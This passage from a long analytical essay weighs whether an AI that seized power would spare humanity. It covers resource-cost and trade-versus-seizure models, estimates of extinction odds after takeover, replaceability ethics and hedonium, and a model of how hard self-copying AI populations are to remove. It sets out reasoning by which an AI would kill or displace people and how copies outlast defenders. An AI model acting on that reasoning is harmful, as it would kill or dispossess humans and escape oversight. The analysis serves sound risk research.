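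That figure assumes a patient mind without rivals. A mind that discounts the future by 10% a year would count a month's delay as a loss of 0.8% of everything, which is eight million times a billionth. A race could make the loss even larger. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one pauses for a month for our sake, it ends up with a third of the universe instead of half.

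### A billionth of what?

If four billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is four galaxies, with perhaps 400 billion stars. Whether giving those up would be a large loss to the mind depends on how it values additional resources.

Suppose first that value rises in proportion to resources, so that twice as many stars are twice as good. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of utility for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. The commenter expected it to spare us, since our solar system is worth far less to it than that. But if sparing us requires giving up 400 billion stars, this AI will kill everyone, even though it counts every death as a loss. Theorem 3 covers this case, in which an agent's concern for a region is real but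 smaller than what it can gain elsewhere.

Now suppose that value flattens out, for example as the logarithm of resources. If a mind with resources W gives up a fraction p of them, its loss is

ln W − ln((1 − p)W) = −ln(1 − p) ≈ p

which doesn't depend on W at all. With p at a billionth, the mind loses about a 700-millionth of what it would gain by doubling its resources. Almost any preference for a living Earth would outweigh that. A mind with a bounded goal that it has nearly met would lose even less.

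"Slight concern" can therefore mean two things. A mind might be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on us, or it might give us a billionth of the weight in its decisions. If a mind of the second sort adds up the weighted value of all its goals, and the returns on its other goals never diminish, it spends nothing on its least important goal. Slight weight leads to slight spending only if the mind's other goals become harder to advance as it gains resources, or if it divides its resources among its goals as a government divides a budget.

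### The argument over sunlight

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) wrote that humans and AIs had no reason for violence because AIs would have the whole universe to expand into. They would leave the Earth "and never look back", much as our ancestors left the East African Rift Valley. The comparison is not very good, since millions of people live in the Rift Valley today. Tipler also thought that AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart, which seems inconsistent with their having no use for the Earth.

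Benson-Tilsen and Soares name Tipler among the people they mean to answer with their model, since its agent can take the Earth as well as the asteroids. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), made the same point with money. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as the Earth's share is of the Sun's output. Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. He could spend it on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants the cookie, and very little on how rich he is. It wouldn't help you much if he spent his money at random either, because he could afford only about two billion purchases at that price, and there are many more things than that to buy.

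Yudkowsky adds that a mind that did care about us wouldn't need a large solar system to keep us alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food takes far more.

The people of Earth are asking Arnault not to take $77 that they already have, rather than to give them $77. Many people who would ignore a begging letter would also refuse to pick a pocket, because they have a rule against taking things or mind what happens to the victim. To a mind with neither concern, the two requests are the same, so Yudkowsky's analogy still works.

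Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, also confined his argument to an AI truly indifferent to us. He pointed out that the number of horses fell dramatically after people got cars, and that the remaining horses are here because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that felt that way about humans wouldn't kill us. But Soares thinks making a very capable AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals we intend.

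The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that this left out the most important question, which is whether an AI would have any preference for or against our survival. He estimated that the AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humanity, so even a tiny preference would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, the good treatment of fictional characters, and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Minds seem to acquire their preferences messily, and there are many ways to care a little about the civilization that built you. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, rather than 99%.

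Most of that 50% came from other causes. AIs at war with each other might grab whatever was closest, and a weak AI might have to kill humans to make itself safe from them. An AI might also have a particular use for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

An AI that didn't care about us might still spare us because someone else did. Aliens it met later might pay for living humans. Another civilization might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war, and reward the ones that behave kindly, so a victorious AI could never be certain that it wasn't in one. Soares accepted that an AI might store our brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doubted that people had this in mind when they asked why it wouldn't just leave us alone. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes added that the aliens would have to value humans in particular, so much that a trillion other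 happy beings couldn't make up for losing us. Any given alien species is unlikely to care that much, but one rich buyer would be enough to give the AI a reason to preserve us.

Christiano and Soares disagree less than their long exchange suggests. Neither expects an indifferent AI to spare us. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of us, which he doesn't count as survival. Nobody has yet observed a mind with the power to take the Earth deciding whether to do so. A September 2024 forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, described the question as unresolved and asked for a more explicit debate.

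### Everyone, someone or a record

Greenblatt estimated what would happen if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or neglected such a minor task. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly, and for some that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

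He then adds deaths from the takeover and from AIs that want to kill people. In total, he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the probability of extinction at about 25%. An AI's slight concern for people does little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for us won't accept even a 1% lower chance of winning.

The first number, the 85% chance of at least slight concern, matters most. The commenter who imagined the AI with 1,000 units per star couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. Neither estimate comes from a measurement, but if we replace 85% with 12% and leave the rest of the calculation alone, a small motive protects people from industry about one time in ten instead of seven times in ten.

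"Sparing humanity" can also mean several things, and a mind that cares only slightly has a reason to choose the option that requires it to give up the least. The amounts below are Greenblatt's rough guesses.

| What the mind keeps | Share of its resources | What it can still destroy |
|---|---|---|
| People and the living Earth | Probably under 10⁻⁹ | The other planets |
| People in shelters | Less than that | The oceans and nearly all other life |
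| Scanned minds running on computers | About 10⁻¹² | Every human body |

A mind could save more resources by keeping fewer people. If it wanted only for the human species to exist, ten thousand people in a shelter would be enough, and they would need roughly an 800,000th of the resources required to house everyone. Storing the scans without ever running them would take even less, and might satisfy a mind that valued us as a source of information. Soares doesn't rule out a small human future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo.

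Greenblatt counts people as survivors if they agree to live on as scans, or would agree after thinking it over. He counts them as dead if the AI scans them against their will or rewires their brains so that they approve of it. If only people with living bodies counted as survivors, more of his outcomes would be deaths. Tipler, the most optimistic person in this dispute, also expected the last humans and the whole biosphere to end up as downloads, because the ageing Sun will eventually destroy the Earth.

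### Would a cleverer mind be kinder?

Some writers think intelligence itself leads to ethics, so good behaviour would not depend on lucky preferences. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Mark Waser (2008) restated his view that ethical behaviour is an attractor for goal-driven systems, a pattern they tend to settle into from many different starting points. On this view, humans behave badly because they fail to see far enough ahead.

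Waser also proposed extending the definition of intelligence to include the "desire to live and work together in an inclusive community", and wrote that there would then be no existential risk. This is true of any mind that fits the definition, but an excellent planner with no wish to live in a community would be just as dangerous if we stopped calling it intelligent. In a later paper, *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser warned that a machine self without a good blueprint could threaten humanity. He discussed giving it moral emotions that it couldn't remove, which would be unnecessary if intelligence reliably led to ethics.

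J. Storrs Hall also argues, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, that honesty is the best policy in the long run and that the smarter you are, the more likely you are to understand this. He says that human criminals tend to have lower IQs than other people. He also says that societies have become more peaceful over 40,000 years, and concludes that better ideas must be responsible because our genes have hardly changed. Finally, he cites World Bank estimates that natural resources make up 26% of wealth per person in poor countries but only 2% in rich ones, where most wealth consists of skills and institutions. A conqueror who took a rich country's land but destroyed its society would therefore lose almost everything worth having.

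All this evidence is about humans, who have similar abilities, share many moral emotions and can usually punish each other. It suggests that intelligent agents cooperate when they benefit from it. Whether they benefit depends greatly on how much they value what others offer, as the World Bank figures show. Our skills are worth a great deal to other people, but a mind that can do every job better and at lower cost would have little use for them, while the 2% that consists of land and minerals would be as useful to it as ever. The evidence doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because a mind could understand all of game theory and moral philosophy and use them only to decide whom it could safely rob.

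Hall saw much of this himself. He warned that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, which could remove the pressure to return favours. He also observed that two agents with different goals will each prefer to control a resource than leave it to the other, which is close to Omohundro's argument. His case is stronger for a world of many AIs with similar powers, where a bad reputation would harm an AI for a long time if it expected to live forever.

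### When trade beats seizure

Hall also relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two people can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Joe spends eight hours making eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for them. You save half an hour, because the widgets took you an hour and a half and the doohickeys would have taken two hours. Joe saves four hours. Hall infers that AIs would gain from trading with us however productive they became.

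The gain is real, but it is a gain over ignoring Joe. Yudkowsky points out that the principle takes for granted that both sides go on existing and keep what they have. Suppose an agent could produce V with the other side's resources, would have to spend C to take them, and gains T from trade. It does better by seizing them if

V − C > T

In Hall's example, T is half an hour of your time a day. If the power that runs Joe's workshop and grows his food could instead run a second worker as fast as you, V is eight hours a day. That is 16 times T, so only C protects Joe.

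V could be much larger for a digital mind. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would generate about 46 kilowatts from that much land, based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight. That is enough for 460 digital workers if each needs 100 watts, as in the earlier example. A person who could keep the field only by trading would need to be worth more to the AI than all 460. This is why horses didn't keep their pastures by working for less, and why, in Yudkowsky's example, Europeans didn't always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

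Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model leads to the same condition, think it is reasonable to expect an AI to trade with us while it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. That period could be important. Hall expected about ten years between the first general AIs and ones significantly more capable than humans. An AI that still needed our help might promise to spare us later. But it would have a reason to break the promise once V − C grew large enough, unless it had bound itself in a way we could check. Hall suggests that AIs could let others inspect their code, but this would work only if we could understand the code.

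The weaker side can also try to raise C. The abstract of a talk on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), notes that posing hard problems seems to be easier than solving them. A weak agent could therefore make itself so complicated that a stronger one would waste resources trying to understand it, and both might prefer peace. Encryption already protects ordinary people's messages in this way. Complexity would do less to protect a forest, because an attacker who wants only the carbon doesn't have to understand the trees.

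Peace among powerful minds might not include us. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another noted that the colonial powers constantly fought each other, but the people they colonized still lost their land.

### What a mind trained on human writing might want

Hall thought AIs would have one advantage over us because they would be made entirely of human ideas, without our animal inheritance. Present AI systems do learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which treats killing people as wrong. This makes them more likely to have some concern for humans than a mind picked at random from all possible minds. But we can't tell from this how strong the concern would be, or whether a mind that understood it would act on it. Human writing also contains many accounts of conquest and cruelty,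 and excuses for both.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness is full of details that could easily have been different. A very different mind that filled in those details its own way would probably develop something we wouldn't recognise as kindness. For example, power corrupts humans, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against. This is a good reason not to expect kindness from a mind that developed independently of us. The argument is weaker for a mind that learned from billions of pages in which people describe those details, although such a mind could learn to describe kindness without becoming kind.

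A commenter on Soares's post suggested that such a mind might acquire something simpler than kindness, a respect for the boundaries of beings that matter morally. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave us alone because we were already here. It would do the same for a species of intelligent octopus. If it later built a more powerful successor, it would try to give the successor a goal that followed the same principle, even if this looked like a waste of resources.

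A wish for the world to contain happy humans is different from this kind of respect, and could be dangerous even if it were strong. People are fond of pugs, and have bred them into dogs that struggle to breathe. A capable mind could go much further with whatever it liked about us. Another commenter argued that caring about "something about humans" may lead a weak mind to keep us alive, but would no longer do so once the mind could get exactly what it wants. If it liked human gratitude, it could run simple simulated people who praised its work all day. Such a mind might also replace us with beings it considered better, and the more it cared, the more resources it would put into doing so.

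Even kind intentions can lead to large changes. Soares expects that humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end wild animals' suffering if they had enough power. A mind that respected boundaries would have less reason to redesign anything, but it would still have to decide whose boundaries counted. If it counted only humans', it might keep us in comfort and use the forests for something else. If it counted those of every animal that can suffer, it would have to decide whether to protect a rabbit from a fox or leave both alone.

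## Creating minds and destroying them

A mind that converts an inhabited planet may kill everyone there and use the matter to run new minds. Even if the new minds were happier or more numerous, we should be wary of treating the conversion as a trade and comparing the totals, because creating a mind and destroying one differ in at least three ways.

Killing someone wrongs that person, while declining to create someone seems to wrong nobody. Someone who decides against creating a mind this year can also still create it next year, but nobody can restore a destroyed mind that left no record. In practice, creating one mind that copies itself is enough to start a population, while ending that population means removing every copy.

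These three differences are independent. Murder would still be wrong if a perfect scan let us restore the victim a week later. A swarm of mindless copying machines might be very hard to remove, even though removing it would wrong nobody. A hermit who had never been scanned would be easy to kill but impossible to bring back. So a mind that rejected one of the three differences might still have to take account of the other two.

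### Making people happy and making happy people

Philosophers have mostly discussed the moral difference in connection with having children. If a couple know that any child of theirs would live in constant agony, most people think they should not have one. If they know the child would be happy, most people think they are free to have it or not. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends this pair of judgements, known as the *procreation asymmetry*, which holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create one just because it would be worth living.

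The philosopher Jan Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967. Broome (2005) quotes his best-known remark, that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Ordinary decisions seem to fit this remark. In an example of Broome's that Frick repeats, we judge a safer road by the people it would save and ignore the descendants they would have, although the descendants' total well-being would be far greater.

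Narveson's reason is that creating happy people doesn't benefit them. A benefit leaves someone better off than before, and before a person exists there is nobody to be better or worse off. He still held this decades later in *Population and Having Children Now*, after he had given up utilitarianism. He does think that good lives are normally a good thing, and that this is a reason to have children. But he thinks people may have children only if they don't significantly harm others, and killing existing people to make room for new ones would violate that condition.

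Frick argues at greater length that people's happiness matters because people matter, not the other way round. A person matters because of certain properties, such as having a good of her own and being able to choose her ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so there is nobody whose missing happiness could concern us. Frick compares creating people with making promises. You shouldn't make a promise you can't keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. You have a reason to make a person happy only if that person exists, just as you have a reason to keep a promise only once you have made it.

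Critics reply that if the absence of a happy person is nobody's loss, the absence of a miserable person is nobody's gain, and we would have no reason to avoid creating misery either. Frick answers that we can have a reason in this world not to bring about another because someone would suffer there. But then, as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Against Conditional Beneficence*, we could equally have a reason to bring about a world because someone would flourish there. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also conclude, in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, that Frick explains the asymmetry only by relying on another that he leaves unexplained.

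Chappell also finds the comparison with promises offensive. Breaking a promise is bad but keeping one is only neutral, so if people were like promises, a human life could be no better than neutral.

The objection about flourishing is a good one, and the asymmetry seems easier to believe than to prove. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer thinks every attempt to defend it has failed, and he concludes that we have a lot of reason to settle planets throughout the galaxy and bring about trillions of happy lives. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, he explores an intermediate position, on which the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in one permits but never requires us to create it.

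### Whether new minds can make up for old ones

On the *total view*, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being, whoever has it. Suppose that 100 islanders can each expect 40 more good years, or 4,000 in all. A machine could kill them painlessly and use the island to run 50 new minds for 100 equally good years each, or 5,000 in all. If this affects nobody else, the replacement is better by 1,000 years on the total view. Someone who agrees with Frick would count the islanders' 4,000 years as a loss, but would not count the new minds' 5,000 years as a gain that offsets it.

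Frick objects that the total view treats people as interchangeable containers for well-being. Chappell replies that a utilitarian can value each person's well-being separately, so that the loss of one person is a real loss even if somebody else gains more. This version of the view is more attractive, but it wouldn't protect the islanders. A machine that regretted each of the 100 deaths would still go ahead if it added up the separate values and found a higher total for the new minds.

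A limit on how the machine may pursue good outcomes would save the islanders. The total view only ranks outcomes. It leads to *replaceability*, the idea that creating new lives can justify ending old ones, only if we add that an agent should always bring about the best outcome it can. Many people reject this addition. They think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even though five survivors are better than one. So this limit would protect the islanders even if Narveson and Frick are both wrong. Pummer's reason to settle the galaxy could be a very good reason to settle empty planets without being a reason to kill anyone.

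A mind that did accept replaceability might not even choose happy replacements. Derek Parfit showed that, on the total view, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of very good ones. For example, eight billion people with 100 units of well-being each have 800 billion units in total, while a trillion minds with one unit each have a trillion. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers accept it, including Tännsjö and Michael Huemer (*In Defence of Repugnance*).

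Caring only about suffering could lead to destruction too. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is all that matters, or nearly all. Critics object that this would oblige them to destroy the world if they could. Knutsson (2017) points out that these critics are often traditional utilitarians, whose own view implies that anyone who could replace humanity with slightly happier beings should do so. The total view can also favour an empty world. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) imagines an AI that discovers that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure. The best possible total is then zero, so the AI exterminates everyone to reach it.

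The moral difference protects people who exist, but it may do little to protect their descendants. A patient mind could leave everyone alive and unharmed, prevent any further births, and begin converting the Earth when the last person died. This would wrong the people who wanted children, but not the children they never had. If people stopped wanting children, it would be harder to say whom the mind had wronged. Thorstad mentions Narveson's and Frick's work among the possible grounds for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, though Frick argues that his view is compatible with concern for humanity's long-term survival.

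### How much well-being a planet could hold

The islanders lost by 5,000 to 4,000, but the real ratio could be far more lopsided. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, several of which don't depend on a controversial theory of what makes a life good.

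The most straightforward is a lower cost of living. A digital mind doesn't need a house, a car or a hospital. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so a star could run about 10²⁵ minds at once. At that rate, the sunlight that reaches the Earth, one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, could run 4.5 million billion minds, or more than 500,000 for every person now alive.

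Each mind might also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future chances to reproduce, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Boredom and satiety also cut our pleasures short. An engineer could design a mind without these limits.

If well-being means getting what one wants, an engineer could create minds whose desires are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would not count such an odd preference toward well-being. Whether the galaxy should be filled with such minds therefore depends on which theory of well-being is correct, and a powerful mind could act on a mistaken one.

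The best size for a mind would also be unlikely to match ours. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, the largest total comes from huge numbers of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, from a few enormous ones. Human-sized minds would be the best choice only if well-being per unit of resources peaked near our own scale.

A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do, but running it twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed alone doesn't produce more experience from the same resources. It does let an existing mind have more experiences each year. This matters to people who agree with Narveson, because it is a way to make someone who already exists happy rather than create a new person.

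### The utilitronium shockwave

A benevolent mind could conclude from these numbers that it ought to convert everything. In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is pleasure. It fills the universe with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and saves resources by leaving out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require. His book *Superintelligence*, quoted by Häggström, adds that simulating human brains would not be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

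The philosopher David Pearce uses the word *utilitronium* for much the same thing. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), he writes that classical utilitarians seem committed to launching self-copying probes at nearly the speed of light to convert all the matter within reach, including humans and animals. He calls this expansion a *utilitronium shockwave*, which is the same wavefront as Moravec's except that its purpose is happiness. In an interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce says that he is a negative utilitarian and that his view doesn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization in this way.

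Hardly anyone finds the prospect appealing. Pearce thinks one reason is that we expect to lose ourselves, so the bliss wouldn't be ours. He doubts that this settles the matter, since people rarely complain of losing their sense of self during intense pleasure and mostly wish the pleasure lasted longer. But unlike the people on a converted planet, they come back afterwards with the same memories and friends.

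Several writers have proposed a compromise. Pearce suggests starting the shockwave outside the living world and leaving an island of ordinary, though much happier, minds. He thinks most people wouldn't object to converting some rock on the far side of the Moon. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the whole Milky Way as a preserve, which would leave a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving humans 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Given how rich such a future would be, it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves. Their 0.01% would be 100,000 times the estimated one-billionth share needed to spare the living Earth.

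Häggström objects to reasoning in fractions. He argues that the decision to spare the Milky Way affects only the Milky Way, so hedonium elsewhere can't excuse it, just as the survival of seven billion other people doesn't excuse a murder. By utilitarian standards, choosing, say, 10²⁴ thriving beings there over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones would be far worse than any crime ever committed on Earth. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for sparing the Milky Way, but he doubts that anyone who puts great weight on this kind of morality can justify it.

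His objection applies to a mind that is certain of the total view and always does what the view recommends. Such a mind would give full weight to the 500,000 potential minds for each living person, however many others it had already created. Shulman and Bostrom instead defend their compromise on the grounds that its supporters might be unsure which moral theory is right or want to avoid a conflict between humans and digital minds. So a benevolent mind would be much safer for us if it had some doubt about its own benevolence, or accepted limits on what it may do to people for the sake of a larger total.

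In the 2025 interview, Pearce argues that no ordinary digital computer can have a unified mind, however complex or fast its program. If so, turning an inhabited planet into computers would kill everyone there without creating any new minds. Pearce admits that this is a minority view. A mind that thought he might be right, but cared only about the expected total of conscious life, would not be much deterred. With 120 times as much life for the same energy, conversion has the higher expected total as long as the chance that digital minds are conscious exceeds 1 in 120. But that mind would still have an excellent reason to find out first whether digital minds are conscious, and Pearce thinks an experiment could settle the question.

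### The price of waiting

Waiting keeps both options open, because a mind that leaves the Earth alone for a thousand years can still convert it afterwards but can't undo the conversion. However, waiting also means doing without whatever the matter could have supported in the meantime.

Bostrom estimated this loss in 2003 for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10¹³ stars. If digital minds could live there, every century of delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential human lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans could live there, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

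Bostrom thought that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses at most about 1% of the time available, while a permanent failure could lose all of it. Reducing the risk of such a failure by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a mind that spent a thousand years finding out whether digital minds are conscious would lose about a millionth of the time available. It could lose even less by building on lifeless planets while it studied the question, because it could reprogram any machines that turned out not to be conscious.

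On Narveson's view, no one is harmed when a second's delay prevents 10²⁹ lives, but delay can hurt people who already exist. Bostrom points out that someone who cares only about existing people still has a reason to want technology to advance quickly, since many of them will otherwise die of old age before it could save them. Those deaths are as irreversible as any caused by conversion. Such a person has to balance speed against safety, while a total utilitarian should nearly always put safety first.

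The wish to keep its options open would give an advanced mind a reason to spare the Earth only while it had something left to learn. Once it was confident that digital minds were conscious and happier than we are, it would gain nothing by waiting, and only a moral limit could stop it from converting the Earth.

It might also try to make destruction reversible by scanning everything first. This would work only if the scans were complete and somebody later wanted to use them. A museum can have the skin of an extinct bird but no record of its song. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person. If it is a new person, the scan preserves a great deal of information but does not save the original person's life.

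### New minds have claims

Creating a mind is also hard to reverse. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that you can't unbirth a child. He imagined someone creating an AI with feelings, which then makes trillions of others like it. These AIs are friendly, pay for their own computers and care about one another, but they most want to make giant cheesecakes. When they ask for the vote, humans can either refuse and become an aristocracy ruling over trillions of people, or agree and risk the AIs turning most of the galaxy into cheesecake.

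Yudkowsky advised against creating such minds until we understand far better what we are doing. The makers of a program without feelings can add them later, and can rewrite the program if its design turns out badly. But once the program is a person, rewriting it without its consent may be something like killing it. Leaving existing minds alive and not creating new ones yet therefore keeps the most options open.

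Narveson and Frick would agree that our obligations change once the new minds exist. Narveson writes that parents have "massive obligations" to a child after it is born, though nobody had an obligation to create it. Under the moral asymmetry, then, digital minds have a strong claim to be treated well once they exist, even though they had no claim to be created.

This opens a way around the rule against killing people to make room for new ones. A mind could first create a trillion happy people on its own hardware and let them multiply until its power supply ran short. It could then point out that these people, who now exist, would die without the Earth's land and sunlight. Shulman and Bostrom note that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we should then transfer all our resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

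Narveson thinks parents should pay the cost of raising their children, and that parents who can't have acted irresponsibly. This suggests that the mind that created a trillion people should be the one to provide for them. But those people would still be in need through no fault of their own, and many people would think it wrong to let them die.

Shulman and Bostrom show how quickly ordinary principles could run into this. A basic income paid equally to everyone would have to shrink as digital minds multiplied, until it was too small to keep a human alive. If the money went where it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. They compare creating digital minds to using a machine that lets people make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste. Societies would surely limit the machine's use, perhaps by requiring parents to show in advance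 that they could support the babies. Societies could apply the same rule to digital minds without treating them worse than humans. If people could copy themselves, societies could also make the copies share a single vote.

Another proposal is to design the new minds so that they want humans to keep their property and rights. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this means manufacturing consent, but they also point out that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, and that a mind could hold this one without inner conflict. It would help just as much if the new minds could be content with a share of the available resources, such as half a galaxy.

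### One success, every copy

A population of self-copying minds would be hard to remove even if everyone agreed that it should go. A simple model, the *birth–death process*, shows why. Suppose that each copy makes new copies at an average rate b, and that defenders remove each copy at an average rate d. Let q be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. Either the defenders remove that copy before it makes another, which has probability d/(b + d), or it makes another first, and then both lines have to die out:

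q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) q²

This has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If the defenders remove copies at least as fast as new ones appear, the line is certain to die out. If b is greater than d, the chance is d/b. For N copies whose fates are independent, every line has to die out, so the chance is

(d/b)ᴺ

If copies appear twice as fast as defenders remove them, a population that starts with one copy dies out half the time, while one that starts with ten dies out about once in a thousand times.

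| Copies at the start | d/b = 0.5 | d/b = 0.9 | d/b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 37% |

Defenders have their best chance when there are only a few copies, but this advantage doesn't last if someone keeps trying. If ten separate attempts each start with one copy and have an even chance of dying out, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand.

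The model also implies that defenders can shrink the population only if a copy lasts, on average, for less time than it takes to make another. If copying takes an hour, they have to find and delete the typical copy within an hour. If they can, even a large population shrinks quickly. Starting from a million copies, with each making one new copy a month and defenders removing copies at twice that rate, only about one would remain after 14 months. In practice, the last copies would probably be the best hidden, so d would fall just when the defenders were close to winning.

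The calculation can also make a population look much safer than it is, because it assumes that the copies live or die independently. Identical programs have identical flaws. If there is a 1% chance that defenders find a flaw that lets them disable every copy at once, the population has at least a 1% chance of extinction, however many copies it has. Shared hardware has a similar effect. If each data centre has one power switch, ten copies in two centres might be no safer than two independent copies, which die out a quarter of the time when d/b is 0.5.

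Copies also need computers to run on, which limits how far they can multiply. Suppose that each copy lasts a month on average and would make two more in that time, but that there are only enough computers for ten. A run of bad luck will eventually remove every copy, after about 20 years on average. With computers for 20 copies, the average wait rises to about 9,000 years, so a fixed limit helps the defenders only if it is very low. They would do better to cut off the electricity, which would stop the copying and remove the existing copies.

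Humans are also a self-copying population, with eight billion members spread over every continent. An enemy would find it very hard to kill us all one at a time. But we all need air, food and a tolerable temperature, and a Dyson swarm that blocked the Sun would take these from everyone at once. Our numbers therefore give us little protection against a mind that can attack what we all need. Such a mind might also remove rival copies far faster than people could, so the rate d depends on who else is around.

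Creating a single mind is usually harder than destroying it. A person takes nine months to be born and about twenty years to grow up, and a digital mind may take years of research to make, but killing the person or deleting the digital mind takes only a moment. With a stored template, however, replacement is quick. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the owner of a digital mind could delete it and immediately start a copy of the newest edition. Economic pressure might make this routine, because the new edition would earn more on the same hardware. A population of such minds could be nearly impossible to wipe out even though most of its members lived for only a few days. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived for centuries, these replacements would cause an enormous number of serious losses without the population ever shrinking.

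## Whether a few expanding minds would be enough

Suppose that 1,000 minds start with equal amounts of industry, and 999 of them are content with what they have. The other mind's industry grows at a rate of 0.5 per year, which is within the range of Binder's estimates. After 23 years, that mind has 99% of all the industry without having taken anything from the others.

The *selection argument* is that if some minds expand and others don't, those that expand will end up with most of the matter in use. What the typical mind wants is therefore a poor guide to what happens to most planets. This holds even if expansion is unwise, rare or unintended.

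### Growing at different speeds

The argument also applies when everyone expands but some do so faster. Take two groups that grow at 0.5 and 0.6 per year, and let the faster one start with 1% of the total. The ratio of its size, F, to the size of the slower group, S, grows at the difference between the two rates:

F/S = (1/99) e^(0.1t)

The faster group has 99% of the total when this ratio reaches 99, so t = ln(99 × 99)/0.1, or about 92 years.

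| Years | Share of the faster group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 46 | 50% |
| 70 | 92% |
| 92 | 99% |

The slower group never shrinks. It grows by a factor of about 10²⁰ over those 92 years, and only its share falls.

No solar system contains enough matter for that much growth. If the two groups start with a million tonnes between them, they use up the mass of all the planets after about 78 years, when the faster group has 96%, still close to a monopoly. But if the rates are 0.5 and 0.51, they use up the planets after about 85 years, and the faster group's share grows from 1% to only 2.3%. So within one solar system, selection strongly favours minds that expand over minds that don't, but there is little time for it to favour minds that are only slightly greedier than others.

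After that, a group can grow only by taking matter from others or by going to other stars. If its frontier advances at a steady speed, the volume it encloses grows with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential growth. A group that travels twice as fast can claim eight times the volume in the same time.

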